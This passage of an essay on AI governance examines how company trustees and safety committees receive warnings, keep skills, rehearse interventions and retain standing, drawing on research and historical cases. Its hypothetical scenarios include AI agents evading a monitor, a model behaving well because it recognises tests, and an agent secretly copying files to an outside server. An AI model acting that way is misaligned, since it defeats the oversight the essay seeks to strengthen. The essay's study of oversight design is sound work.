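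The assessment of research speed had the same problem on a larger scale. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but sounded much more certain. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

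Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, and arguably a safety reason. Redaction has varied a good deal between exercises. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The November report dealt with how Anthropic makes progress, which its competitors would like to know.

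The holder should still receive unredacted reports, directly from the evaluator. Trustees owe duties to the company's mission and can sign confidentiality agreements, so the commercial reasons for withholding information from competitors do not apply to them.

### Whether warnings reach the holder

One of the OpenAI agreements does this. Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, including results on internal models that Transluce may not publish. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can raise concerns with the committee directly if that is not enough. Goodfire's work is at the other extreme. Mowshowitz quotes a description of its main audience as OpenAI's internal researchers and comments that this seems a lot like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but it mostly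 informs management.

METR's right to publish guarantees that its conclusions reach Anthropic's trustees, but publication alone would give them only what the company's competitors can also read. If METR's full findings went only to the executives whose safety case it had examined, the trustees would have to rely on those executives to summarise criticism of their own work.

The route a warning takes matters as much as the number of sources. Suppose AI agents at a company have been evading a monitor. An engineer reports this through an employee hotline, and an embedded evaluator notices it too. Each channel has a 60 per cent chance of getting the warning to the trustees. If the channels fail independently, both fail in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of cases, so the trustees hear the warning 84 per cent of the time.

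Now suppose that both channels run through the company's legal office, and that warnings get lost only there. The office forwards 60 per cent of warnings, and when the same warning arrives through both channels, it forwards both versions or neither. The trustees then receive 60 per cent of warnings, the same as with one channel, and adding more sources that report through the office does not raise that share.

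| Routes to the trustees | Chance that the warning arrives |
|---|---|
| One channel | 60% |
| Two independent channels | 84% |
| Three independent channels | about 94% |
| Any number of channels through one office | 60% |
| The same office, plus a separate channel that works 30% of the time | 72% |

If trustees who hear the warning have a 90 per cent chance of judging it correctly and a 90 per cent chance of having their decision obeyed, they succeed about 68 per cent of the time with two independent channels and about 49 per cent with the shared office. The last row of the table is the most useful for designers, because it shows that even a poor channel is worth having if it bypasses the office that filters the others.

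Reporting channels are usually only partly independent of each other. At OpenAI, an employee without prior approval who wants to warn Apollo's team has to accept that the company will hear of it, so the employee's route and the evaluator's both depend partly on OpenAI. Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation before publishing what employees said, which gives the two routes another shared point of failure, although Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses. Transluce's direct line to the committee avoids both problems, but it covers only one assessor for six weeks. A permanent line would be easy to set up, because it needs only a contact on the committee's own staff and a clause in each evaluator's agreement that lets the evaluator use it without telling management first.

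## Keeping the holder able to judge and act

Suppose an evaluator warns the trustees of an AI company that a new model behaves well in safety tests partly because it recognises the tests. To judge how serious that is, somebody on the trustees' side has to know how such tests work and how their results can mislead. To act on it, the trustees have to assemble a quorum, agree on what to demand, find a replacement director who can start that week, and sign papers that a court would accept. People keep up the expertise needed to judge a warning by working in the field, but acting on one takes practice with the power, and trustees who almost never use it get hardly any. An AI researcher may have years of expertise but not know how to remove a director, while a retired judge may have the opposite problem.

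### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles on how skills decline when people stop using them. It expressed the loss as *d*, the change in average score since the end of training divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Time without practice | Average *d* | Number of results |
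|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

The article's abstract gives the last figure as a *d* of −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 92 per cent of freshly trained people would beat the average person who had gone a year without practice. That is a worse decline than Arthur and colleagues convey when they describe it as performing at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level.

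These losses are large, but the table cannot be used to schedule refresher courses. It seems to show people losing less in two months than in two weeks, which is implausible for any single skill. The studies behind each row tested different tasks, mostly in laboratories.

A newer analysis of 457 reports, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), found a steadier decline. After about six and a half months without using a skill, people had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training, and after about 13 months they had lost half of the speed. The analysis covers skills with a physical component, so its results may not apply to reading a risk report. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which reviewed workplace-relevant research, found a milder average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear link between the loss and the length of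 disuse.

Nobody can therefore say how many months a trustee can safely go without practice. But Arthur and colleagues found that skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and using an oversight power is almost entirely mental work. People also lost far more when the later test took place in a different setting from the training (−2.07 against −0.94), although the larger figure is based on only four results. Trustees may face such a change of setting if they learn the removal procedure from slides in a boardroom and have to recall it on a conference call at midnight.

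### Why people miss rare events

People who search for something every day can also get worse at finding it if it rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) that first showed this. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

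People who miss more targets when targets are rare might have become less able to see them, or might have started to demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. Rarity raised people's threshold for saying "yes" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from everything else. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, so the true average may be lower.

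Expertise did not reliably prevent people from missing rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher share of those cancers than when they later read the same mammograms in a batch where cancer was common. A trustee body that appoints distinguished AI researchers will understand the evidence better, but its members may still set their threshold for deciding that something is wrong too high.

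Some of this caution makes sense. Let *p* be the chance of a crisis in a given period, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a crisis. To keep the expected cost down, a holder should take a step when the evidence is more than

(1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*M*

times as likely to appear in a crisis as in a quiet period. With a crisis in one period out of a hundred, and equal costs for both mistakes, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely. If missing a crisis costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, evidence that is only slightly more likely in a crisis is enough. The mistake is to let rarity raise the threshold while forgetting how much a miss would cost. A short delay has a much smaller *F* than a dismissal, so weaker evidence can justify it.

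Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Trustees get similar feedback, since every uneventful quarter seems to confirm that they were right to leave the company alone.

Practice with frequent targets can lower the threshold again. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment in which Wolfe's group inserted blocks of 40 X-ray images, half containing a target, into a long run in which only 2 per cent did. People then missed fewer of the rare targets, but they raised more false alarms, and in other studies such effects wore off within a few dozen images. Chen and Howe then tried adding so many known fakes that 44 per cent of all images contained a target. They found no convincing evidence that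 people got better at telling targets from harmless shapes.

In some drills, the right decision should be to leave the company alone. If every drill presents a crisis that warrants intervention, the trustees will mostly learn to intervene more readily. That helps a body that has drifted into always refusing, but it also makes a mistaken dismissal more likely.

### From individuals to committees

A person searching images makes hundreds of decisions, each within seconds. Trustees can spend days on one case, ask for more evidence and argue with each other, so there is no reason to expect them to miss exactly 30 per cent of crises. They probably still demand more evidence for rare events, because that tendency comes from what people expect to find.

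Having several members helps less than one might hope, because they often fail together, as reporting channels do. Chen and Howe note that in Wolfe's experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. But the evidence is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites work in which pairs of readers, and observers who divided the targets among themselves, missed fewer targets. Trustees who all read the same management summary may likewise miss the same problems. They could instead assign each member a different risk and separate documents, and have everyone write down a view before the meeting.

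Committees also lose experience when members leave, keeping only what remains in their files and with their staff. Suppose each of five trustees has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all five have left is 7 per cent four years after they last used their power, 57 per cent after ten years, and 99 per cent after 28 years, the average gap between true alarms in the earlier example.

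Short refreshers can restore much of the skill that people lose between uses. *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality* found clear deficits in resuscitation among German practice teams, most of which had trained within the previous three years. About three hours of practice on their own premises improved many of the measures. The Dutch air force repeats its teamwork training every three years because, according to *Crew resource management in the ICU*, research in military aviation found that the effects had faded by then. Neither case closely resembles removing a director, but both suggest that a committee could reasonably start with a rehearsal every year or two.

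### Choosing members, staff and terms

A committee of generalists has to accept the company's account of technical questions, or someone else's. One technical member helps, but the others will tend to defer to that person, who then effectively decides the hardest questions alone. With two, the others can at least hear them disagree. The other seats should include someone who has run an organisation in an emergency and someone who knows corporate law well enough to notice when the company's lawyers are stalling.

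Technical members are hard to keep. If they stop working in AI, their knowledge quickly goes out of date, and if they continue, they may develop a conflict of interest.

Most trustees are part-time, and one who gives two days a month works 24 days a year. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about 137 working days, so that trustee would have needed more than five years to do it alone. But five full-time trustees would have little to do on most days, because they would almost never use their power, and they would probably start doing the directors' job. It seems better to keep the trustees part-time and employ a small full-time staff whose director attends every meeting, keeps the procedures current and remembers the last case.

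On-call advisers suit work that comes in bursts, such as litigation or an urgent test of a model. The holder has to sign them up beforehand, because many large law firms and AI consultancies already work for the big developers, and it can take weeks to find one without a conflict of interest and agree on confidentiality terms. The holder's funding also has to be beyond the company's reach in a dispute. The company could pay for the staff each year and put enough extra money for several months of litigation into an account that only the trustees can draw on.

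Staggered terms keep experienced people on a committee. If five trustees serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year, a yearly exercise has one newcomer and four people who have done it before. If all the terms ended together, every fifth exercise would start with five beginners. Governors of the US Federal Reserve have 14-year terms, one of which expires every two years, but slow appointments still left the Board two members short in March 2008. Trustees therefore also need a deadline for filling vacancies and somebody else who can fill them if the deadline is missed.

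### Anthropic's trustees since 2023

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and can re-elect each other (see loops). Short terms make it easy to part with a trustee who does not contribute, but a year is barely long enough to learn how a company like Anthropic works. The trust therefore depends on renewing its members' terms, but many members have left.

| Trustee | Background | Period on the trust |
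|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security policy | Since June 2025 |
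| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics and central banking | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | Since October 2026 |

Nine people have held the five seats in a little over three years, and only Shah has served throughout. Based on these dates, the trust has not had five members since December 2023, and on average nearly a third of its seats have been empty since then. Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, according to Anthropic (2026). Kahn reports that he left after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, so the trust lost his knowledge to the company.

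The replacements are impressive, and Bernanke has experience of using a dormant power, which most trustees lack. Anthropic describes how he led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when it revived its emergency lending power. He knows what it is like to use such a power over a weekend with incomplete information and too few colleagues. Stubbs brings scientific judgment, and he sits on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) adds that he had been a senior adviser on generative AI at Harvard, where he helped to secure access to models including Claude. But none of the four current trustees made a career in AI research. The trust has had no alignment researcher since Christiano left in April 2024, and it should appoint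 one to the vacant seat.

### Christiano's appointment at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has the expertise that Anthropic's trust lacks. Its chair is the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and Christiano joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped "to help provide expertise and assistance in a critical moment". He did not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and stressed that these numbers were his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

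Four per cent a year is about 1 per cent a quarter, the rate of crises in the examples above. A colleague who privately thinks the rate is a hundred times lower should, by the same formula, demand evidence about a hundred times stronger before agreeing to act. The two could read the same file with equal skill and vote in opposite directions. It would help if committee members wrote down their estimates of *p* and of the two costs while nothing is happening. They probably won't agree, but they will know in advance what they disagree about, and nobody will be able to adjust an estimate to fit the decision they prefer.

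Such expertise can also be lost quickly. Christiano served on Anthropic's trust for less than a year, and if he left OpenAI's committee as soon, it would lose its only alignment specialist. Like most researchers, he is better known for understanding AI systems than for confronting a company's management, so his appointment adds more to the committee's judgment than to its experience of challenging management.

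### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Even an expert committee member works mainly from other people's analysis. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team produced much of the analysis of catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

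Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams now have responsibility for particular risks. The two sides disagree about whether a group organised this way is still a team, and outsiders cannot settle that.

It matters more to the committee who combines the separate assessments. Specialists who sit with the cybersecurity researchers may well assess cyber risks better than a central team could, but some dangers involve more than one subject. A model that is moderately good at hacking and moderately good at improving AI systems might pass both assessments and still be able to break out of a test and make use of its freedom. Constantin argued that no single team now had "the whole picture", though OpenAI could reply that Jain does. The committee can find out by asking who signs the combined assessment, whether that person can delay a release, and how many people work on risks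 that span several subjects. It should also require notice before the company reorganises the staff the committee relies on, since a reorganisation can weaken the committee's judgment even if its powers stay the same.

### How to run a useful exercise

In a tabletop exercise, the real decision-makers rehearse their response to an invented crisis. This lets a holder practice using its power, which its real work almost never does, but only if the exercise resembles a real crisis. Here is how one might go for a trust that can remove directors.

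The trustees know that an exercise will take place during the year but not when. On a Friday evening the organiser, an outsider hired by the trust, sends them a message marked as an exercise. It reports that an AI agent has been copying files to an outside server and that management has decided to continue the training run. The organiser records how long it takes to reach each trustee and assemble a quorum. The trustees must take part themselves because their deputies will not have a vote in a real crisis.

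The evidence arrives in pieces over the weekend, and some of it is wrong. An engineer says the agent hid what it was doing. The company's security chief says the copying was an authorised backup. A log that would settle this is missing, and the trustees have to request it from somebody at the company who has been told to respond as slowly as the rules allow. They must vote by Sunday evening, even without the log. Discussing options is not enough, because people can do that for hours without finding out whether they would choose one.

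If they vote to remove a director, they complete the papers. These would include the written removal, the notice to the company's secretary, the new director's consent to serve, and an application to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides disputes over who is validly a director. The trust's lawyers should have drafted them in advance, and the exercise will show whether the drafts still match the current charter. Everyone marks the papers as a rehearsal but otherwise treats the decision as binding.

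Afterwards the organiser lists what went wrong. Each item needs a named person to fix it, a deadline and a check that the fix works. A trustee's telephone number may have changed, or two trustees may each have thought the other had the authority to sign. Such faults are easy to fix, but any of them could delay the response to a real crisis by a day.

The company will reasonably worry that a leaked rehearsal could look like news of a real crisis, which is dangerous if its shares are traded. The organiser can reduce the risk by using a fictional company, marking every page as part of a rehearsal, and telling one or two senior people at the real company beforehand. The trustees should not let the company choose the date or the scenario.

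### Bank-failure rehearsals

Financial authorities have the most developed practice of holding rehearsals for their most senior officials. If a bank with large operations in New York, London and Frankfurt fails, officials in all three have to act within a weekend, and each has to trust that the others will not seize local assets for local creditors. Since 2014 the heads of the responsible bodies have met to rehearse "resolution", the legal process for closing or restructuring such a bank in an orderly way.

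The people who hold the power attend the exercises in person. Participants in an early one included Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, and the governor of the Bank of England, Mark Carney, according to the UK Government. The EU's banking authorities joined in 2016. Six events had been held before the 2022 exercise, whose expected participants included the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, according to regreport.info's *International exercise Saturday focuses on GSIB resolution, cross-border resolution* (2022). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, scheduled the latest for 18 April 2026 to coincide with the spring meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, when many of these people are in Washington anyway (FDIC, 2026).

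That last detail is worth copying because busy people attend an exercise more readily if it falls next to a meeting they already have to attend, and a regular slot survives staff changes. The series also brings together everyone whose cooperation a decision would need. For an AI trust, those people would include the company's secretary, its general counsel and whoever can actually stop a training run.

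The bank exercises are weaker in other respects. The authorities announce them in advance, so they do not test whether anyone can assemble a quorum at short notice. FDIC's *U.S., European Officials to Hold Planned Coordination Exercise on Cross-Border Resolution Planning* (2016) called that year's event a "discussion exercise", which is easier than signing an order. The announcements list aims such as better understanding and stronger coordination, but not what went wrong or who would fix it. Authorities have good reason to keep a bank's weaknesses secret, but they could publish how many faults they found and how many they have fixed. Planning also does not guarantee that officials will carry out the plan, as Switzerland showed in 2023 when it rescued Credit Suisse through a takeover instead.

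### Exercise Cygnus and the unfinished repairs

Britain held a good pandemic exercise in 2016 but failed to finish fixing the weaknesses it found. Exercise Cygnus rehearsed an influenza pandemic from 18 to 20 October. Its report found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", according to *Lloyd*, an article by Peters in the local government magazine The MJ. That finding came more than three years before Covid-19 arrived.

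Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons. A government analysis listed eight as fully addressed and six as partly addressed, with work continuing on the other eight (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023, *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation*). The inquiry dates the analysis to 26 June 2020, several months into the pandemic, so the government had probably fully addressed at most eight lessons before 2020.

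Judging by the analysis, progress may have been slow partly because the government's programme of work did not match the lessons one for one. A committee of ministers commissioned the programme in February 2017, and the lessons informed it, but anyone checking whether the government had dealt with lesson 14 would have had to work it out from several projects. The lessons also failed to reach some of the people who needed them. According to Peters, the Covid inquiry heard that Whitehall had kept them secret from local government, which would have had to run much of the response.

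Cygnus was of some use. After it, officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which is partly why Parliament could pass the Act within a week. The draft bill was ready when ministers needed it, but many of the broader plans were not. The inquiry later recommended holding regular UK-wide exercises and publishing their findings, and the UK Government (2025) has been reporting on its progress with both.

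### Exercises about AI

Exercises about AI crises have often served purposes other than preparing a particular holder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. Players in these exercises take roles such as the US president or the head of an AI company and see where events lead. This is a good way to discover unforeseen problems, but it does not show what the real president or chief executive would do, or give them any practice.

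The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, came closer to a working rehearsal. In 2024 it ran two exercises in which officials and companies responded to security incidents involving AI. These led to a playbook, published in January 2025, that participants could use to share information about such incidents, though sharing information is much less contentious than halting a model. A trust or safety committee could borrow scenarios from both groups, but it would have to use its own members and legal papers, and rehearse a decision it has the power to make.

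### Small decisions as practice

Real decisions might provide some of the practice that drills do, as routine lending to banks did for the Federal Reserve before 2008. Anthropic's trust also makes a modest number of ordinary decisions. Anthropic announced that one of these, the choice of Vas Narasimhan as a director, gave the trust's appointees a majority on the board. To choose a director, the trustees have to look for candidates, discuss what the board lacks and vote.

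Filling the board seat did not make the trustees confront anybody, because the company welcomed their choice. The trust also let this kind of practice lapse soon afterwards, when it left another board seat empty for months while it was itself short of trustees.

Trustees can safely decide which events the company must report to them, whether its safety staff have enough resources, and whether to order an outside test. The usual objection to giving trustees more small decisions is that they will end up managing the company and sharing the blame for its mistakes. That objection is weak for these decisions but strong for prices, products and hiring, which trustees should stay away from.

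Ordering a test is probably the best way for the trustees to practice using their powers. They have to identify a doubtful claim, choose a tester, spend their own money and make the company cooperate, all without deciding what the company sells. They could do this once or twice a year, choosing a claim that might be false, because after a long run of reassuring results they would just come to expect another. Each test would also show whether the company hands over the model on time when the trustees insist.

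## Keeping the holder accepted as entitled to act

A holder with good information and practised members still depends on other people to carry out its decisions. It has legal authority if a court would uphold a decision, and standing if people comply without waiting for the court and let it keep its power afterwards. A holder can have either without the other. In 1975 Australia's governor-general dismissed a prime minister, almost certainly lawfully, and officials obeyed within hours, but he spent the rest of his life defending the decision. A contract restricted the right of Ben & Jerry's owner to remove the company's independent directors, but nearly all of them had gone within weeks of the owner changing the rules in December 2025.

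### Where standing comes from

A holder's standing depends mainly on what outsiders can check. Before it acts, they can look at who chose its members and whether the process was fair, whether those members owe anything to the company they oversee, whether the rules for using the power are public, and how well the holder has dealt with smaller matters. After it acts, they can read any reasons it gives and see whether anyone independent will examine the decision.

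These sources of legitimacy can partly replace each other. Judges in most countries never face an election, but they hear cases in public, apply rules that existed before the case, give written reasons and know that a higher court may overturn them. An elected minister needs these safeguards less because voters can remove the government. The trustees of an AI company don't answer to voters and usually have no appeal body above them, so they have to be strong on nearly every other source of legitimacy.

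The psychologist Tom Tyler and his team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who regarded the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and that their sense of that legitimacy depended more on fair treatment than on getting the result they wanted. An investor about to lose a billion dollars will probably care more about the result than a driver disputing a ticket does. But most people who hear about a trustee body's decision will have much less at stake, and fair procedure may well decide how they react.

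### Who can defeat a lawful decision

Employees can refuse to work for the new leadership, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Investors can withhold money or vote to end the arrangement. A court can suspend a decision while it hears the case, which may give a company time to release the model in dispute. Governments can change the law or pressure the holder, and the public can boycott a product or complain to politicians.

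If each of these five groups had a 10 per cent chance of blocking a decision, and they acted independently, the decision would survive about 59 per cent of the time. In practice they influence each other. Employees who own shares worry about the share price, as investors do, and politicians notice when thousands of voters are angry. Winning over one group early therefore improves the holder's chances with the rest, while a hostile group can make others hostile too.

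Employees want to know who will run the company next week and whether their jobs are safe. Investors want to know where the intervention will stop, and a judge wants to know whether the holder followed its own procedure. A holder that has prepared only a legal justification will have little to tell employees and investors.

### The Australian dismissal of 1975

Gough Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in Australia's House of Representatives but not in the Senate, which can refuse to pass a budget. On 16 October 1975 the opposition, led by Malcolm Fraser, voted in the Senate to delay the budget bills until Whitlam agreed to an election for the House. Fraser justified the delay by pointing to a scandal over ministers' attempts to borrow billions of dollars abroad through an unorthodox middleman. The vote succeeded partly because a Labor senator from Queensland had died in June and the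 state's conservative premier, breaking with convention, had the state parliament replace him with a critic of Whitlam. If a loyal Labor senator had filled the seat, the vote would probably have tied and so failed.

Whitlam refused to call an election for the House and expected some opposition senators to give way. The government had enough money to last until about the end of November.

The governor-general represents the monarch and normally acts on ministers' advice, but the constitution allows him to dismiss ministers. Whitlam had chosen Sir John Kerr, a former chief justice of New South Wales, for the post. Nobody had ever used the power against a prime minister, and lawyers disagreed about whether anyone still could. The opposition's legal spokesman published an opinion that Kerr could and should act, and the government's law officers prepared a contrary one.

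Kerr sought his own advice in private. Over several months he discussed his position with Sir Anthony Mason, a High Court judge, but the public did not learn of these discussions until 2012. On 10 November he obtained a letter from the chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, a former minister in a Liberal government. Barwick advised that a prime minister who could not get a budget through Parliament had to call an election or resign, and that Kerr could dismiss one who did neither. Whitlam had earlier told Kerr not to consult Barwick.

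On 11 November Whitlam went to Kerr's residence to ask for an election for half the Senate. Kerr handed him a letter of dismissal. Fraser was already waiting in another room, and Kerr made him caretaker prime minister on condition that he get the budget passed and call an election for both houses. Labor's senators, who had not heard the news, helped pass the budget that afternoon. The House then voted no confidence in Fraser and asked Kerr to recall Whitlam. Kerr kept the Speaker waiting until he had dissolved Parliament.

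Public servants, the police and the armed forces accepted the new government at once. Whitlam told his supporters to stay angry until polling day, but he campaigned instead of resisting, and Bob Hawke, who led the trade unions, argued against a general strike. On 13 December Fraser's coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the House.

The election did not restore Kerr's standing. Demonstrators followed him to public events, and he left office in December 1977, earlier than he had planned. The government then appointed him ambassador to UNESCO, but he gave up the post before starting it because of the outcry. Many voters evidently wanted Whitlam's government gone but did not approve of how Kerr had removed it.

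### The case for Kerr, and his failure to warn

Kerr's defenders point out that the constitution gave the Senate power to block a budget and that somebody had to end the deadlock before the money ran out. Holding an election before the summer holidays also meant calling it by about mid-November. Kerr left the choice of the next government to the voters, who chose decisively within five weeks.

His critics reply that Whitlam still had the confidence of the House, which is what entitles an Australian prime minister to govern. The government had more than two weeks' money left, and some opposition senators later said their side was close to giving way. Kerr had also taken advice from judges who might have had to rule on the case. The confidence of the House does not settle the matter, because a government that cannot pay its staff cannot govern for long. The argument about timing is better,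 because someone who holds a last-resort power should be able to show that the other options have run out, and on 11 November they had not quite run out.

Kerr's silence is the hardest part of his conduct to defend. He had what Bagehot called the right to warn, but he never told Whitlam that he would be dismissed unless he called an election. Mason said in 2012 that he had advised Kerr to give that warning. A warning might have produced an election without a dismissal, and if Whitlam had still refused, many more people would have accepted the dismissal. In 1932 Sir Philip Game, the governor of New South Wales, dismissed the state's premier, Jack Lang, only after writing to him about an unlawful order and asking him to withdraw it or resign.

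Kerr stayed silent because he feared that Whitlam would ask the Queen to replace him. In July 2020, after the High Court ruled for the historian Jenny Hocking, Australia's National Archives released more than 200 letters between Kerr and the palace. They show that by September 1975 Kerr was discussing his possible removal. The Queen's private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, answered in October that the Queen would dislike such a request but would in the end have to follow her prime minister's advice. On 4 November Charteris wrote that the power to dismiss existed but that Kerr should use it only as a last resort. After the dismissal, Kerr explained that he had thought it "better for Her Majesty not to know in advance".

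Hocking reads the letters as evidence that the palace encouraged Kerr. The journalists Paul Kelly and Troy Bramston read them as evidence that Kerr decided alone, and his own explanation supports them on the narrow question of whether the palace knew the date. But the letters also count against Kerr, because he had spent months telling the palace about options that he kept from the prime minister. His silence toward the prime minister was therefore a settled policy, not a last-minute decision.

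They also show that his fear was realistic. If Kerr had been secure in his post until the dispute was over, he could have warned Whitlam openly. An AI trust that thinks the company can replace its members, change its rules or cut off its money will have the same reason to act without warning. The simplest protection is to bar any change to the holder's membership, rules or funding once it gives written notice that it is considering action. The bar would last until the holder had decided or a fixed period of perhaps 60 days had passed.

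In 1977 Australians repaired one fault by voting to amend the constitution so that someone from the same party normally replaces a senator who dies or resigns. They did not change the Senate's power over budgets or the governor-general's power of dismissal. No governor-general has dismissed a prime minister since, but no Senate has forced another election by delaying a budget either, so nobody knows whether the dismissal power has weakened.

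### The independent directors of The Times

Kerr had enough standing to be obeyed on the day. The independent directors of The Times found it hard to protect even one editor.

Rupert Murdoch bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981. The British government allowed the purchase without a competition inquiry, on conditions meant to protect the papers' independence. The company could not appoint or dismiss either editor unless a majority of the independent national directors approved, and the editors were to control political opinion in their pages. Breaking the conditions was a criminal offence.

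In March 1982, after a year of quarrels, Murdoch asked Harold Evans, the editor of The Times, to resign. Evans refused, and under the conditions Murdoch could not dismiss him without the directors' approval. But Murdoch controlled the budget, and some senior colleagues wanted Evans to go. Evans resigned after about a week, so the directors never voted. Their power to block a dismissal could not have made the job bearable for an editor whose owner and deputies wanted somebody else.

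The directors did later use their powers with some success. In January 2013 the company chose new editors for both papers before the directors had agreed. The directors suspected that it planned to merge the titles, so they made it call both editors "acting" for about eight months. They had enough standing to insist on procedure in this case, where no editor was resisting and the newsroom was not divided. In 2022 the government released the company from the conditions at the company's request. The directors' power had depended mostly on government support, which a later government had no particular reason to keep providing.

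### How Ben & Jerry's lost its independent board

The board of Ben & Jerry's had far more power than the directors of The Times. Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000 under a merger agreement that appears in Cohen's *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022). The agreement gave the board, most of whose members were independent, "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The board could stop the chief executive from introducing a product or approving an advertisement. The independent directors nominated their own successors, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors requested it in writing.

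Unilever kept control of finance and operations, made the final decision on the annual business plan, and appointed the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board. It also promised money for charity, much of which went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. After ten years, Unilever could stop funding the foundation if it judged the foundation's work no longer "reasonably acceptable".

For two decades the board used its powers and got its way fairly often. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which argues the directors' side of the later lawsuit, credits the board with keeping a Vermont factory open and resisting cheaper ingredients. Relations broke down after 2021, when the company chose to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the brand rights there without the board's consent, the directors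 sued, and the two sides settled in December 2022.

The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever was blocking statements about Gaza and later about President Trump. They also allege that Peter ter Kulve, then head of Unilever's ice cream business, told the chief executive, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to fire him if the board did not change. In March 2025, Unilever told the board that it meant to replace the chief executive and gave the board four days to respond. Unilever denies censoring anyone and says he resigned voluntarily.

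On 6 December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, with ter Kulve as chief executive. Within ten days Magnum had adopted a new code of conduct and a nine-year limit on directors' service that counted years already served. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported in January that six of Ben & Jerry's eight directors had gone. The limit had disqualified three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

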